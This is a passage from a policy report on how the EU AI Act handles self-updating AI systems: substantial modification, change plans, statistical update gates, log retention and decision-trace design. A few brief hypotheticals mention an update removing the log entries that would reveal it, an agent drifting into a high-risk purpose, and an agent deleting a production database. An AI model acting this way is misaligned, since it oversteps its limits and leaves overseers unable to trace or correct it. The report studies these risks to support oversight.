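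- HR periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. The retailer has a strong case if the vendor planned for this retraining and set limits on such shifts. A line in the documentation stating only that customers may retrain the model would be much weaker, because nobody would have assessed the results.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. A vendor that offers a setting can hardly claim not to have foreseen its use, so it would be sensible to test the whole permitted range or make the range narrower.
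- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy. The vendor may know little about how its supplier trained the new model. It could plan the tests that any replacement must pass, but it could not describe the replacement itself in much detail.

How often a system needs reassessment thus depends largely on the scope of its initial assessment. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that scope. A vendor that seeks a broad assessment must prove more at the start, but it and its customers will face fewer reassessments later.

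Small changes can also add up. The lender in the earlier example could lose 7.8 percentage points of accuracy over 78 nights without any single version failing its test. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It says regulators should weigh the benefit of this check against the extra work for companies, and it recommends that routine updates generally remain outside the regime. Companies that update software often would benefit from that recommendation, and CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the report appears. The argument for it is still reasonable, because a company that risks a full reassessment with every update may delay the ones that would make its system safer.

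It is also unclear how the Act treats trial runs, such as sending a random tenth of live cases to an updated version before adopting it. A regulator could regard this as putting a modified system into use. The provider could call it research, which the Act largely exempts before release, but the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing of high-risk systems under supervision, with requirements that include a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of those affected.

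General-purpose assistants fit the scheme least well, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to measure changes against. An HR employee might start by asking an assistant to summarise applications and gradually come to rely on it for comparing candidates, without anyone deciding to adopt a hiring system. An agent with access to company software might take on part of that work while pursuing a broader task. Article 25(1)(c) covers a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, but CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

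### A hospital where a permitted update upsets other systems

A change can stay within its approved limits and still cause problems elsewhere. CERRE's second invented case is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious if A rated the patient high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward for signs of deterioration, with tighter alarm limits for those A rated high-risk than for the rest. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

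A's vendor recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, under a change plan declared in advance. The new version is more accurate for elderly patients, and CERRE thinks the change probably would not be a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores. Suppose A used to rate 20% of patients as high-risk and now rates 14%. Six in every 100 patients would then get loose alarm limits from C instead of tight ones. The new ratings may describe those patients' surgical risk more accurately, but C's vendor never checked whether looser limits were safe for them. C may therefore miss more cases of deterioration, even though nobody has changed it.

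No single vendor has clearly made a substantial modification, yet the combined risk from the four systems has changed. Article 25(4) of the Act requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and assistance they will provide, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. But CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies in such a chain should notify one another of changes.

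FDA's approach would not automatically solve this problem either. A change plan's impact assessment covers the manufacturer's own device, and A's manufacturer may not know which other products a hospital has connected to A. The duty to inform users of each update would at least give the hospital a chance to act. It could run the new version of A alongside the old one for a few weeks, count how many patients change category, and ask the makers of B and C whether their systems are still valid with the new scores. The hospital is best placed to do this because it may be the only party that knows how all four systems fit together.

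### A statistical gate for updates

Advance approval depends on a reliable test for each new version. Ordinary statistical tests become less reliable with repeated use. If a test has a 5% chance of accepting any one harmful update, it is more likely than not to accept at least one of 14 independent harmful updates. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good makes the problem worse.

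*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system that addresses both problems. Sengupta works at the bank JPMorgan Chase, but the experiments are on software repair, not lending. The language model's weights stay frozen. The system can change only a small "adapter", which chooses among a fixed set of written strategies, and the surrounding "harness" of prompts, tools, memory and other settings.

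Each proposed change must pass a test, called a gate, before it is admitted. The gate is anytime-valid, meaning that its error guarantee holds no matter how often the system checks the results or when it stops. The system also issues a certificate for each round, which records the decision, the measurements behind it and the amount of the error budget used. The certificates form a ledger that an auditor can examine.

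For changes to the harness, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It scores each result between 0 and 1 and calculates

B = L(R_new − R_old) − ε · W₁(R_new, R_old)

Here R_new and R_old are the two versions' scores, and L is a cautious lower estimate of the average gain. W₁ measures the distance between the two score distributions, and ε represents how strongly a change in the system alters the situations it will later face. The second term therefore makes the gate stricter when an update might change the conditions it is tested under. The gate admits the new version if B is at least −t, where t is a small tolerance, and otherwise keeps the old one.

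The gate also has a total error budget, δ₀, for the whole sequence of updates. The *k*th test that draws on the budget may use

δₖ = δ₀ / (Z · k · log²(k + 1))

where Z is a constant that keeps the total within δ₀, however many tests follow. With a budget of 5%, the first test may use about 3.1 percentage points and the tenth about 0.026. The 78th may use only about 0.001, or one chance in 100,000. Later updates thus need stronger evidence, but the cost grows much more slowly than those figures suggest. The number of test cases needed to detect a given gain increases roughly with the logarithm of 1/δₖ, so the 78th update would need a little over three times as many as the first.

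Sengupta tested the wider system on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using four language models. With GLM 5.2, the system solved 28 tasks, compared with 24 for a control designed to isolate the effect of the added mechanisms. With a GPT model, the figures were 34 and 29. The choice of language model affected the results more than the mechanisms did. Sengupta ran each configuration only once, so the gains of four and five tasks could partly reflect chance.

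These results also do not test the harness gate, which Sengupta left out of the live runs because it took too long. Other controllers with gates did run, and Sengupta reports, based on the event logs, that the system's mechanisms prevented regressions. The experiment therefore gives some evidence for the general design but none for the harness gate, the part most like a regulator's acceptance test. Sengupta also does not prove that the statistical methods keep their established guarantees when a system proposes its own changes and influences its own test data. The correction requires a known limit for ε, which a lender or hospital might struggle to establish.

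The gate tolerates a small loss at each step, and these losses could add up, so it would still need to compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved. The regulator would also have to accept that the gate may refuse every update for a long time, because Sengupta designed it to keep the old version whenever the evidence is insufficient.

### Can a plan approve behaviour that nobody has tested?

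The main objection to advance approval is that it covers versions that do not yet exist. A plan narrow enough for a regulator to foresee every version may permit too little change to be useful, but under a wider plan the regulator may be approving behaviour that nobody has tested. Even ten optional, independent modifications to a device allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Testing the original device, each change alone and all ten together covers 12 of them.

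Defenders of these plans can reply that the regulator approves a procedure for changing the device, which includes testing each version before release. The manufacturer does not have to test all 1,024 configurations if it will sell only five. A version that fails is not released, and if monitoring shows that a version passed by mistake, the manufacturer can withdraw it. Freezing the model would not eliminate untested behaviour, because a frozen model is also used on patients and in circumstances that its tests did not cover.

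This answers the arithmetic well, but the whole arrangement then depends on the quality of the tests. An average score can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose an update raises a lender's accuracy by one percentage point for 98% of applicants and lowers it by 25 points for the other 2%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.48 points, so a gate based only on the average would admit the update, given enough data. FDA's emphasis on bias and on checks for unintended deterioration reduces this risk, but a manufacturer can check only the groups and failures it has thought to measure.

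It therefore makes sense for a plan to allow a wider range of changes where tests can cover more of what might happen. A lender can test a cut-off score at every value between 0.45 and 0.55 before seeking approval, and then move it freely within that range. The lender cannot test every note that a language model might write into its memory, so an approval could set tighter limits on how many decisions a new note may influence before an employee reviews it, and require the lender to remove the note's effects if the review finds a problem.

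## Which logs does the law require, and for how long?

A company can show that its system stayed within approved limits only if it has records of what the system did after release. The EU AI Act requires such records for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that the system be able to produce logs, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep them for at least six months. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its documentation for ten years. These requirements are worded generally, and some compliance guides present them as stricter than they are.

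### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. In its recitals the legislators explain that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. There are now two dates:

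- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include ranking job applicants and assessing individuals' creditworthiness;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I).

The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26, but they do affect who has to follow those articles (full text in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit particular duties, including those in Articles 12, 18 and 19, where sector law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

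The amended Article 111(2) matters more for self-updating systems. A high-risk system placed on the market or put into service before the article's cutoff date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Suppose a lender puts its system into service in November 2027 and lets it retrain every night. The lender could argue that each retraining carries out the original design, so the logging duties never begin. A regulator might reply that by 2029 the system has little in common with the one from 2027. Either side would need records to prove its point, but the lender would argue that the Act never required it to keep them.

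### What the system must be able to record

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This is a rule about design: the provider has to build a system that can write logs. The logging must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or that may result in a substantial modification;
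- the provider's monitoring of the system after release;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it does not mention the model version, the input, the output or the contents of memory. A provider can infer that it needs to log some of these, since it is hard to monitor a changing system without knowing which version was running, but it must decide which ones and defend that decision.

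The reference to substantial modification is most relevant to updates. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects compliance or alters the purpose the system was assessed for, so a log needs to capture signs of both. At the lender, signs of a compliance problem might include a widening gap between the error rates of two age groups, or a growing distance between the current model and a fixed reference model. Applications for business loans might be a sign of a new purpose if the system was assessed only for personal loans.

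The amount of detail the lender records about each event also matters. In the earlier example, the lender's model lost 7.8 percentage points of accuracy over 78 nights without failing a single nightly test. Anyone who plotted the nightly scores would see the decline, but a log that recorded only "passed" or "failed" would show 78 passes. Article 12 favours recording the scores because it covers situations that "may result" in a substantial modification, and the purpose is to notice the problem before it has fully developed.

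An investigator cannot tell from a log alone whether a modification was substantial. They also need the technical documentation, where the provider recorded the changes it had planned and their limits.

### The stricter list for remote biometric identification

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a watchlist, Article 12(3) sets a minimum. The system must be able to record:

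- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database it checked the input against;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose the police run such a system at a railway station from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and it scans 40,000 faces and reports three matches. The minimum log could consist of the start and end times, the watchlist, the three matched images and the names of the officers who checked the matches. It would not have to include anything about the other 39,997 faces, so it would not help someone investigate why the system had missed a wanted person.

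The four items on the list also don't directly record which model produced which match. If the supplier installed a new model at noon, an investigator could work out which matches came from it only if each match had its own timestamp and a separate record showed when the new model went live. The watchlist also changes as police add and remove names, so the name of the database is of little use later unless somebody can also recover what it contained at the time.

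The European Commission's *Article 26* sets extra duties for police who search recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person. Officers must document each search in the police file and make the record available on request to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. They need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. If that authority refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

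### Does Article 12 require immutable or per-decision logs?

Vendors and consultants sometimes claim that high-risk systems need immutable logs, or a log entry every time the model produces an output. *EU AI Act*, a compliance article for financial firms, lists "tamper-evident records" among the evidence the Act demands. *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)*, a guide from a compliance firm, gives four mandatory items for high-risk AI: an activation timestamp, a reference to the input database, the identity of the people reviewing the results, and the system configuration at the time.

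The wording supports neither account. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention immutability, tampering or the integrity of logs. Three of the guide's four items resemble the biometric list, which does not apply to lenders or employers. The fourth, system configuration, is not in Article 12, though it would be very useful for a self-updating system.

The argument for some protection is stronger. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be secure against cyberattack, and an authority could reasonably doubt whether a log that any employee can edit undetected gives an appropriate level of traceability. That would justify controls on who can write to the log, and perhaps a way to detect changes, but not a log from which nothing can ever be removed. Such a log could put its owner in breach of other duties, since data protection law may require a company to delete personal data, and the police must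 delete personal data after a refused authorisation.

Article 12 covers relevant events, not all outputs, so its wording also contradicts the claim that every inference must be logged. Even the list for biometric systems requires start and end times only for each period of use. The lender could conceivably log retrainings, failed tests, alarms and employee interventions, but not ordinary refusals. The log would then have no record of the applicant's refusal on 3 March, when nothing unusual happened.

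That would be a poor design for a system that makes decisions about individuals, though. The lender could not compare refusals across groups or trace a complaint to a model version. A provider might well conclude that appropriate traceability for lending means an entry for each decision, and an authority might agree. Because that conclusion depends on what the system is for, it would not automatically apply to an AI component that adjusts a machine thousands of times a second.

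Official guidance may eventually narrow the disagreement. According to Agence Europe's May news brief *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission will issue further guidelines to help companies comply with the high-risk obligations.

### Who keeps the logs

Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute edition of the Act, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6) sets the same condition for deployers. Control will usually depend on where the system runs. If a retailer uses a hiring system on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably holds the logs, but the retailer does if it installs the system on its own computers. If both have copies, both must keep them. A lender that built its own system is both provider and deployer.

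A company that is neither the provider nor the deployer can also hold relevant records. For example, the vendor's hiring system might send each application to a language model hosted by another firm. That firm's records may be the only evidence of which model version processed the application, but Article 19 does not require it, as a component supplier, to keep them for the vendor. The vendor would have to secure access through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them.

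Both articles require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. They specifically mention data protection law, which can shorten the period and also govern what the logs contain. Neither article specifies when the six months start, but the natural reading is that each entry's period begins when the system writes it.

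If EU financial services law governs the internal processes of a bank or other financial institution, the institution must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. This spares a bank from running two archives with different rules, but it also means that the bank cannot determine how long to keep a log from the AI Act alone. It is not entirely clear whether the six-month minimum still applies, so a cautious bank would keep its logs for at least that long.

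*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their particular AI systems and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

The ten-year period that appears in many summaries of the Act comes from Article 18, and it does not apply to logs. As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* shows, the provider must keep the following for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service:

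- the technical documentation;
- the documentation of its quality management system;
- documentation of any changes approved by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses conformity;
- the notified body's decisions and other documents;
- the EU declaration of conformity.

The Act also requires member states to arrange for these documents to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes down. Article 19 has no such provision for logs.

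A self-updating system's technical documentation contains the plan for predetermined changes, such as a promise that nightly retraining will keep error rates for different age groups within three percentage points of one another. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years, but the logs that would show whether the system stayed within that limit may be gone after six months. An investigator in the fourth year could therefore read the plan but have no way to check whether the system followed it. Test reports for individual versions might fill the gap if the provider treats them as part of its documentation.

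Under the amended Act's new Article 75a(6), the Commission's AI Office may order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess its compliance, which can include logs. This power covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises directly, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Many financial institutions' systems fall outside it. An order also cannot recover anything the company has already deleted.

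### What the draft standards add

Two technical standards are meant to make Article 12 more specific. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to design logging for AI systems in general. prEN 18229-1, from the European standards body CEN, refers to the ISO/IEC text and connects it to the Act. Both are voluntary. But if the EU cites the finished European standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding requirements, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

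Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, while prEN 18229-1 had only reached the stage where national standards bodies comment on it. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, formally CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers will have the standard about six months before the first deadline.

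ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version circulated for a vote in November 2025, makes risk the main criterion for deciding what to log. Providers must consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which to record. They must explain these choices in the technical documentation, along with their retention policies, the precision of their timestamps and what the system does if its log storage fills up. Events that could trigger a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, model drift and human intervention.

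The draft is closer to the vendors' account than Article 12 is, though still some way from it. Its list of triggers includes a user's request and the outcome, which could produce an entry for each decision in a lending system. The draft also requires organisations to identify what protection their logs' integrity and confidentiality need, but it lists checks for tampering only as something logging "can include". A company could therefore follow the draft by using a tamper-evident log, or perhaps by using strict access controls instead.

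*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association VDE, covers the later clauses. Logs should contain details of errors and how the system handled them, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Organisations set rules on who may read, write or delete entries, and should store long term only what regulation or other law requires.

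CEN's draft adds a demanding test of traceability. The logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it conformed to "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose. This test suits a locked system well, but if a system retrains nightly, the version placed on the market may have been in use for only one day. Presumably a later version conforms if it stays within the changes that the provider planned, but the definition does not mention planned changes. The test also covers the system as a whole, so a log could pass it and still lack the detail needed to explain one applicant's refusal.

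If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until it is possible to identify the harm and attribute it to its cause. For a hospital system that wrongly ranks a patient as low-risk, that could take years. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so the rule could also apply to hiring and lending, although a refused loan is often easier to reverse than an injury.

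Surprisingly, neither draft has a clause devoted to continuous learning. The ISO/IEC introduction calls for safeguards against harmful drift, unintended behaviour and the absorption of biased or erroneous data, but an introduction imposes no requirements. The more useful provisions address continuous learning indirectly. Model drift can trigger a log entry, and logs can include snapshots of the model's state. CEN's draft has a section on events that may indicate a substantial modification and another on continually reassessing which events to log, which makes sense if the system may develop new ways of failing. Its definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not occur. At the lender, that would cover a night when the retraining job failed to run and the previous day's model stayed in service under the new day's label.

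The ISO/IEC introduction leaves open whether an AI system can adapt its own logging as circumstances change or needs a person to do it. If the system can rewrite its own tools and workflow, having a person adapt the logging is safer, because an update could otherwise remove the log entries that would have revealed it.

### The periods side by side

| What the company keeps | Who keeps it | For how long | Must alteration be detectable? |
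|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | As long as suits the purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) contain no such rule |
| Automatic logs at a financial institution covered by the separate rule | The institution, as provider or deployer | As part of its financial services documentation | Depends on the financial rules |
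| Remote biometric identification logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Same general minimum; police must delete personal data after a refused authorisation | Article 12(3) contains no such rule |
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, notified body approvals, declaration of conformity | Provider | Ten years from market release or entry into service | Article 18 contains no such rule |
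| Data covered by an AI Office retention order | The company that receives the order | As the order requires | Article 75a(6) contains no such rule |
| Logs under draft prEN 18229-1, where harm is irreversible | Provider | Until the harm can be identified and attributed | Draft ISO/IEC 24970 leaves the level of protection to the organisation |

Other record-keeping rules may apply to the same system. Securities brokers in the US must follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, algorithmic traders in the EU must follow Delegated Regulation 2017/589, and employers in California must follow that state's rules on automated-decision data. Meeting the AI Act's minimum does not excuse a company from a stricter rule, so a company in one of these groups also has to check how its sector's rule requires records to be stored and for how long.

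### A complaint after seven months

Suppose a retailer's hiring system rejects an applicant on 3 March 2028, and she complains seven months later, on 3 October. The Annex III duties have applied since December 2027, so the retailer had to keep any logs of the rejection that it controlled until at least 3 September. If it deletes log entries after exactly six months, it will have deleted those about her 30 days before she complains.

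The deletion was lawful only if six months was appropriate to the system's purpose. She could argue that this was too short for a hiring system, because rejected applicants may need longer to learn of a problem and take advice. The retailer could answer that it met the stated minimum and that data protection law discourages keeping applicants' data longer than necessary. Both arguments are possible because the Act does not tie the period to any deadline for complaints. The vendor's technical documentation would still exist and show how the system was supposed to work, but not how it had handled her application.

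The outcome would differ for other systems, even with the same dates. A bank covered by the financial rule would keep the logs with its financial services documentation, possibly for much longer. A hospital using AI in a medical device would have had no AI Act duty to log a decision made in March 2028, because the rules for such products begin that August. If any of these organisations had received the complaint in August instead, it could have suspended deletion for that case while the entries still existed.

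Self-updating systems can lose important evidence even when a complaint arrives promptly. For example, suppose the lender's system logged its note about resort workers on 15 January 2028, the note went out of date when the resort announced its closure, and the system used it in a decision on 20 June. The lender must keep the June entry until at least 20 December, but by the natural reading it may delete the January entry on 15 July. If a complaint arrived on 3 October, less than four months after the decision, the lender could show that the note had influenced the outcome but might no longer be able to show where the note came from or who had approved it.

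A lender can avoid this by starting the retention period for a change record at the last decision that relied on the change. If the system stops using a note in June, the lender would then keep the January entry until at least December. For weights, the period could be very long, because each nightly model may build on the one before it, and a change made in the first week can influence decisions for as long as the system runs.

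## What must the record of a single decision contain?

A lender that keeps its logs for years still cannot account for a refusal if the entries lack the necessary fields. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in companies' AI Act compliance, treats six fields as mandatory: the system's ID, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. Article 12 of the Act lists no mandatory fields for most systems. With only those six, an employee could confirm that the lender's system refused the applicant on 3 March, but could not tell which weights, notes or instructions it used. The tool therefore also reports a gap when log entries do not link to version information that would let someone reproduce the result.

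### Inputs, outputs and the steps between them

A decision trace should contain the input as the system received it. At the lender, this means the application form and the credit file the system fetched that morning. The output includes the score, the cut-off applied to it and the resulting refusal. Timestamps for the application's arrival and the decision show when the case occurred relative to updates and other cases.

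If the system used tools, each call needs its own entry with the tool's version, the parameters, the reply and any effect, such as a letter sent to the applicant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single entry covering a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a check is too coarse to trace a fault to its source. It also recommends separating observations from interpretations. A credit bureau's reply of "no employer on file" is an observation, while a language model's conclusion that the applicant is therefore unemployed is an interpretation and may be wrong. An investigator who has only the model's statement cannot tell whether the bureau or the model made the mistake.

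Many systems run automatic checks before they act, such as a rule against lending to anyone under 18. The trace should identify each check, its version and its result. For human approvals, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, under which the record should include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. Recording what the approver saw is also useful, because an employee who saw only "score 0.41, refuse" had much less chance of catching an error than one who saw the whole file.

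### Identifying the system state

The trace must also identify the system's state when it made the decision. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies the weights more precisely than a model name because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The lender can identify its instructions, tools and workflow settings the same way. It also has to save the files themselves, because a hash can confirm that a saved file is the right one but can't be used to rebuild it.

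The trace should list the notes the system retrieved from memory, in order and in their exact wording. The simplest method is to save the complete text that the program sent to the language model, which also shows whether the program cut anything to make the text fit. If the system handles two cases at once and tries to edit the same note for both, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording which version the system accepted and the rule it used to reject or merge the other.

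Decoding settings control how a language model chooses each word fragment of its answer. The trace should include the temperature, which determines how much chance enters the choice. It should also include the maximum length of the answer and the random seed, if the software uses one.

A system that never changes could leave most of these state fields out of its traces. Its owner could record the weights, instructions, tools and settings once, at release, because every decision would share them. If the system had two or three releases a year, an investigator could still work out which version made a decision from the timestamp and a list of release dates. That method fails for a self-updating system, because its memory can change from one case to the next and, during an update, some servers may run the new model while others still run the old one. The system therefore has to write the identifiers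 into each trace as it makes the decision. Both kinds of system need to record the inputs, outputs, tool calls, checks and human review for each decision.

### Linking a decision to the changes behind it

A trace identifies the model and notes that the system used, and change records explain how they came to be there. *SkillHone* (2026), which describes a system that revises an agent's written skills, stores each step of development as

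hₜ = (qₜ, rₜ, eₜ, oₜ)

where q is the diagnosis of a problem, r the proposed revision, e the evidence from testing it and o the outcome. The outcome may be to accept the revision, reject it, ask for more changes or postpone the question. An ordinary comparison of two versions shows how the files differ, but not which problem the change was meant to solve or which alternatives failed. Because SkillHone also keeps rejected revisions, a later reader can check whether someone has already tried a fix.

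*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) adds links between records. In its framework, each version of a skill points to its parent, each run points to the version in use, and a named snapshot stores the set of versions that were active together. An investigator can start from one run and follow the links back to the skill's first version.

Neither the four-part record nor the version links identify who had authority to make a change. The Brown University framework from Ojewale and colleagues fills this gap by logging people's decisions alongside technical events. Software writes the technical events, which include the start of a training run, a test result, a deployment and a change to the serving configuration. People write three other kinds:

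- an approval, for example of a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout;
- a waiver, which permits a departure from a normal control within a set time or scope;
- an attestation, a formal statement about matters such as data licences or the completeness of testing.

Each of these includes the person responsible, their reasons, the models or deployments covered, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. All events share these core fields: an event ID, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, IDs for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, and codes that link each entry to the previous one. A regulated sector can add rules to this core, such as requiring an approval event before any deployment event.

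Each change record for the lender's nightly models could point to a single logged approval of the retraining schedule. Suppose that on the night before the refusal, the test comparing error rates between age groups did not finish, and the head of credit risk allowed the new model to be used for one day without it. In the Brown framework, this is a waiver with an owner, a reason and an expiry time. A log of technical events alone would show the deployment and the unfinished test, but not whether anyone had accepted the risk.

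The core has no separate ID for memory or instructions, so the lender would have to put these IDs in the details or add fields for them. With added fields, the lender could also search from a change to the decisions it affected. If an employee discovered that a note was wrong, the lender could then find every applicant whose case used it.

A change can fail even when its record contains a diagnosis, good test results and an approval. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) tested an agent that builds a library of skills from its own experience on a computer. In tasks using the image editor GIMP, the system sometimes accepted repeated edits to a skill but still failed the task that had prompted them. Change records should therefore link to results from after a change was accepted, as well as to the tests run before.

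### The Agent Flight Recorder's event schema

A more detailed design for agents' actions comes from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They have in mind disputes such as the aftermath of an agent deleting a company's production database, when investigators need to know what ran, which safeguard examined it and whether a person approved. Their recorder stores each action as an event with eight fields:

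- **Intent:** the tool and arguments that the model proposed.
- **Policy evaluation:** the checks that examined the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version in force.
- **Human approval:** whether someone approved the action, who and when, and the request that person saw.
- **Execution:** the command or request that actually ran, with its exact parameters.
- **Effects:** what the tool returned or changed.
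- **Context provenance:** hashes of the retrieved sources, references to earlier tool outputs, and whether the action ran in a test or live environment.
- **Code provenance:** hashes of the agent's software, its tools and any skills it had loaded.
- **Delegation provenance:** which other agent requested the action, and how much authority it passed on.

Recording intent and execution separately is useful because software between the model and the tool can alter a request. If the lender's model generated a request for one person's credit file and the connecting software fetched the file of another person with the same name, the two fields would differ, and an investigator would know to check the software.

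The schema fits the lender's problem less well in other respects. It has no fields for the model's weights or decoding settings, so the lender would need to add them. Without them, the recorder could record the credit bureau query precisely without identifying the nightly model that produced the score of 0.41. This omission is understandable in a design for investigating harmful actions, where the command that ran may matter more than the exact model behind it. The notes would count as retrieved sources, but a hash of a note does not preserve its wording.

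### A trace of the 3 March refusal

The invented trace below combines these designs. In this version of the lender's system, a language model hosted by a supplier reads notes on earlier cases and gives each applicant a risk label. A conventional model then computes the score from the label, the application and the credit file.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | D-0142, trace format 3 | How should a reader interpret the fields? |
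| Time | Received 3 March, 09:14:07; decided 09:14:31 | When did the lender decide? |
| Input | Saved copies of the application and of the credit file fetched at 09:14:12 | What did the lender know about her? |
| Scoring model | Hash 7c1e…, change record C-1184 | Which weights scored her? |
| Language model | Supplier's dated model name and request number | Which hosted model did the lender ask for? |
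| Instructions and workflow | Prompt 12, workflow 8, cut-off 0.50 | Which rules applied? |
| Memory | Notes 118 and 204, saved in full | Which earlier cases could have influenced the result? |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, limit of 300 tokens, no seed | How much chance did the settings allow? |
| Tool call | Credit bureau query with parameters and reply | Did the lender fetch the right file? |
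| Checks | Identity rule 4 passed; age rule 2 passed | Did she fail an automatic rule? |
| Output | Risk label "medium"; score 0.41; refused | What did the system decide? |
| Human review | None before the letter; employee R-07 could overrule | Could a person have changed the outcome? |
| Changes | C-1184, under schedule approval P-3 and waiver W-17; C-1102 (note 118); C-1187 (note 204) | Who allowed the model and notes into use? |

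The links in the decision record lead to more detail. Waiver W-17 records that the scoring model went into service without the age-group comparison. C-1102 shows that an employee approved note 118 in January. C-1187 shows that the system wrote note 204 at 08:52 on the morning of the decision, after another applicant's case, and that nobody had reviewed it.

The trace includes a format number because *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises that each trace record the version of its schema. Without it, if the lender later changed "score" from the probability of repayment to the probability of default, someone reading the March trace might mistake 0.41 for the probability of default.

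Like any log, the trace does not explain the score. It does not show whether she would have passed without note 204, or why the language model labelled her "medium".

### Should the trace include the model's reasoning?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that text might seem to explain the label. Supporters of logging it want developers to record how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In its guidance on secure agents, Google asks for intermediate reasoning steps to be logged where feasible. If the language model had written that note 204 described a similar borrower who had hidden a debt, an investigator would have a lead to check that the label alone does not provide.

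Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder keeps only the action the model proposed and leaves out its reasoning. They argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, and that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns. They add that providers' contracts may forbid customers to log the traces.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* provides good evidence for the first of these points. It explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. After an upgrade, the same field in a company's traces would contain a different kind of text. The company could record the format along with the text, so instability is more a reason to label reasoning carefully than to leave it out.

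Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that the encrypted reasoning records the company returns to customers can contain private information. But the lender's trace already includes a credit file, so the lender needs strict access controls anyway. Whether a contract forbids keeping the reasoning depends on the supplier, so a deployer would have to check its own. Anthropic's terms prohibit unauthorised distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to train another), which is narrower than a ban on keeping records.

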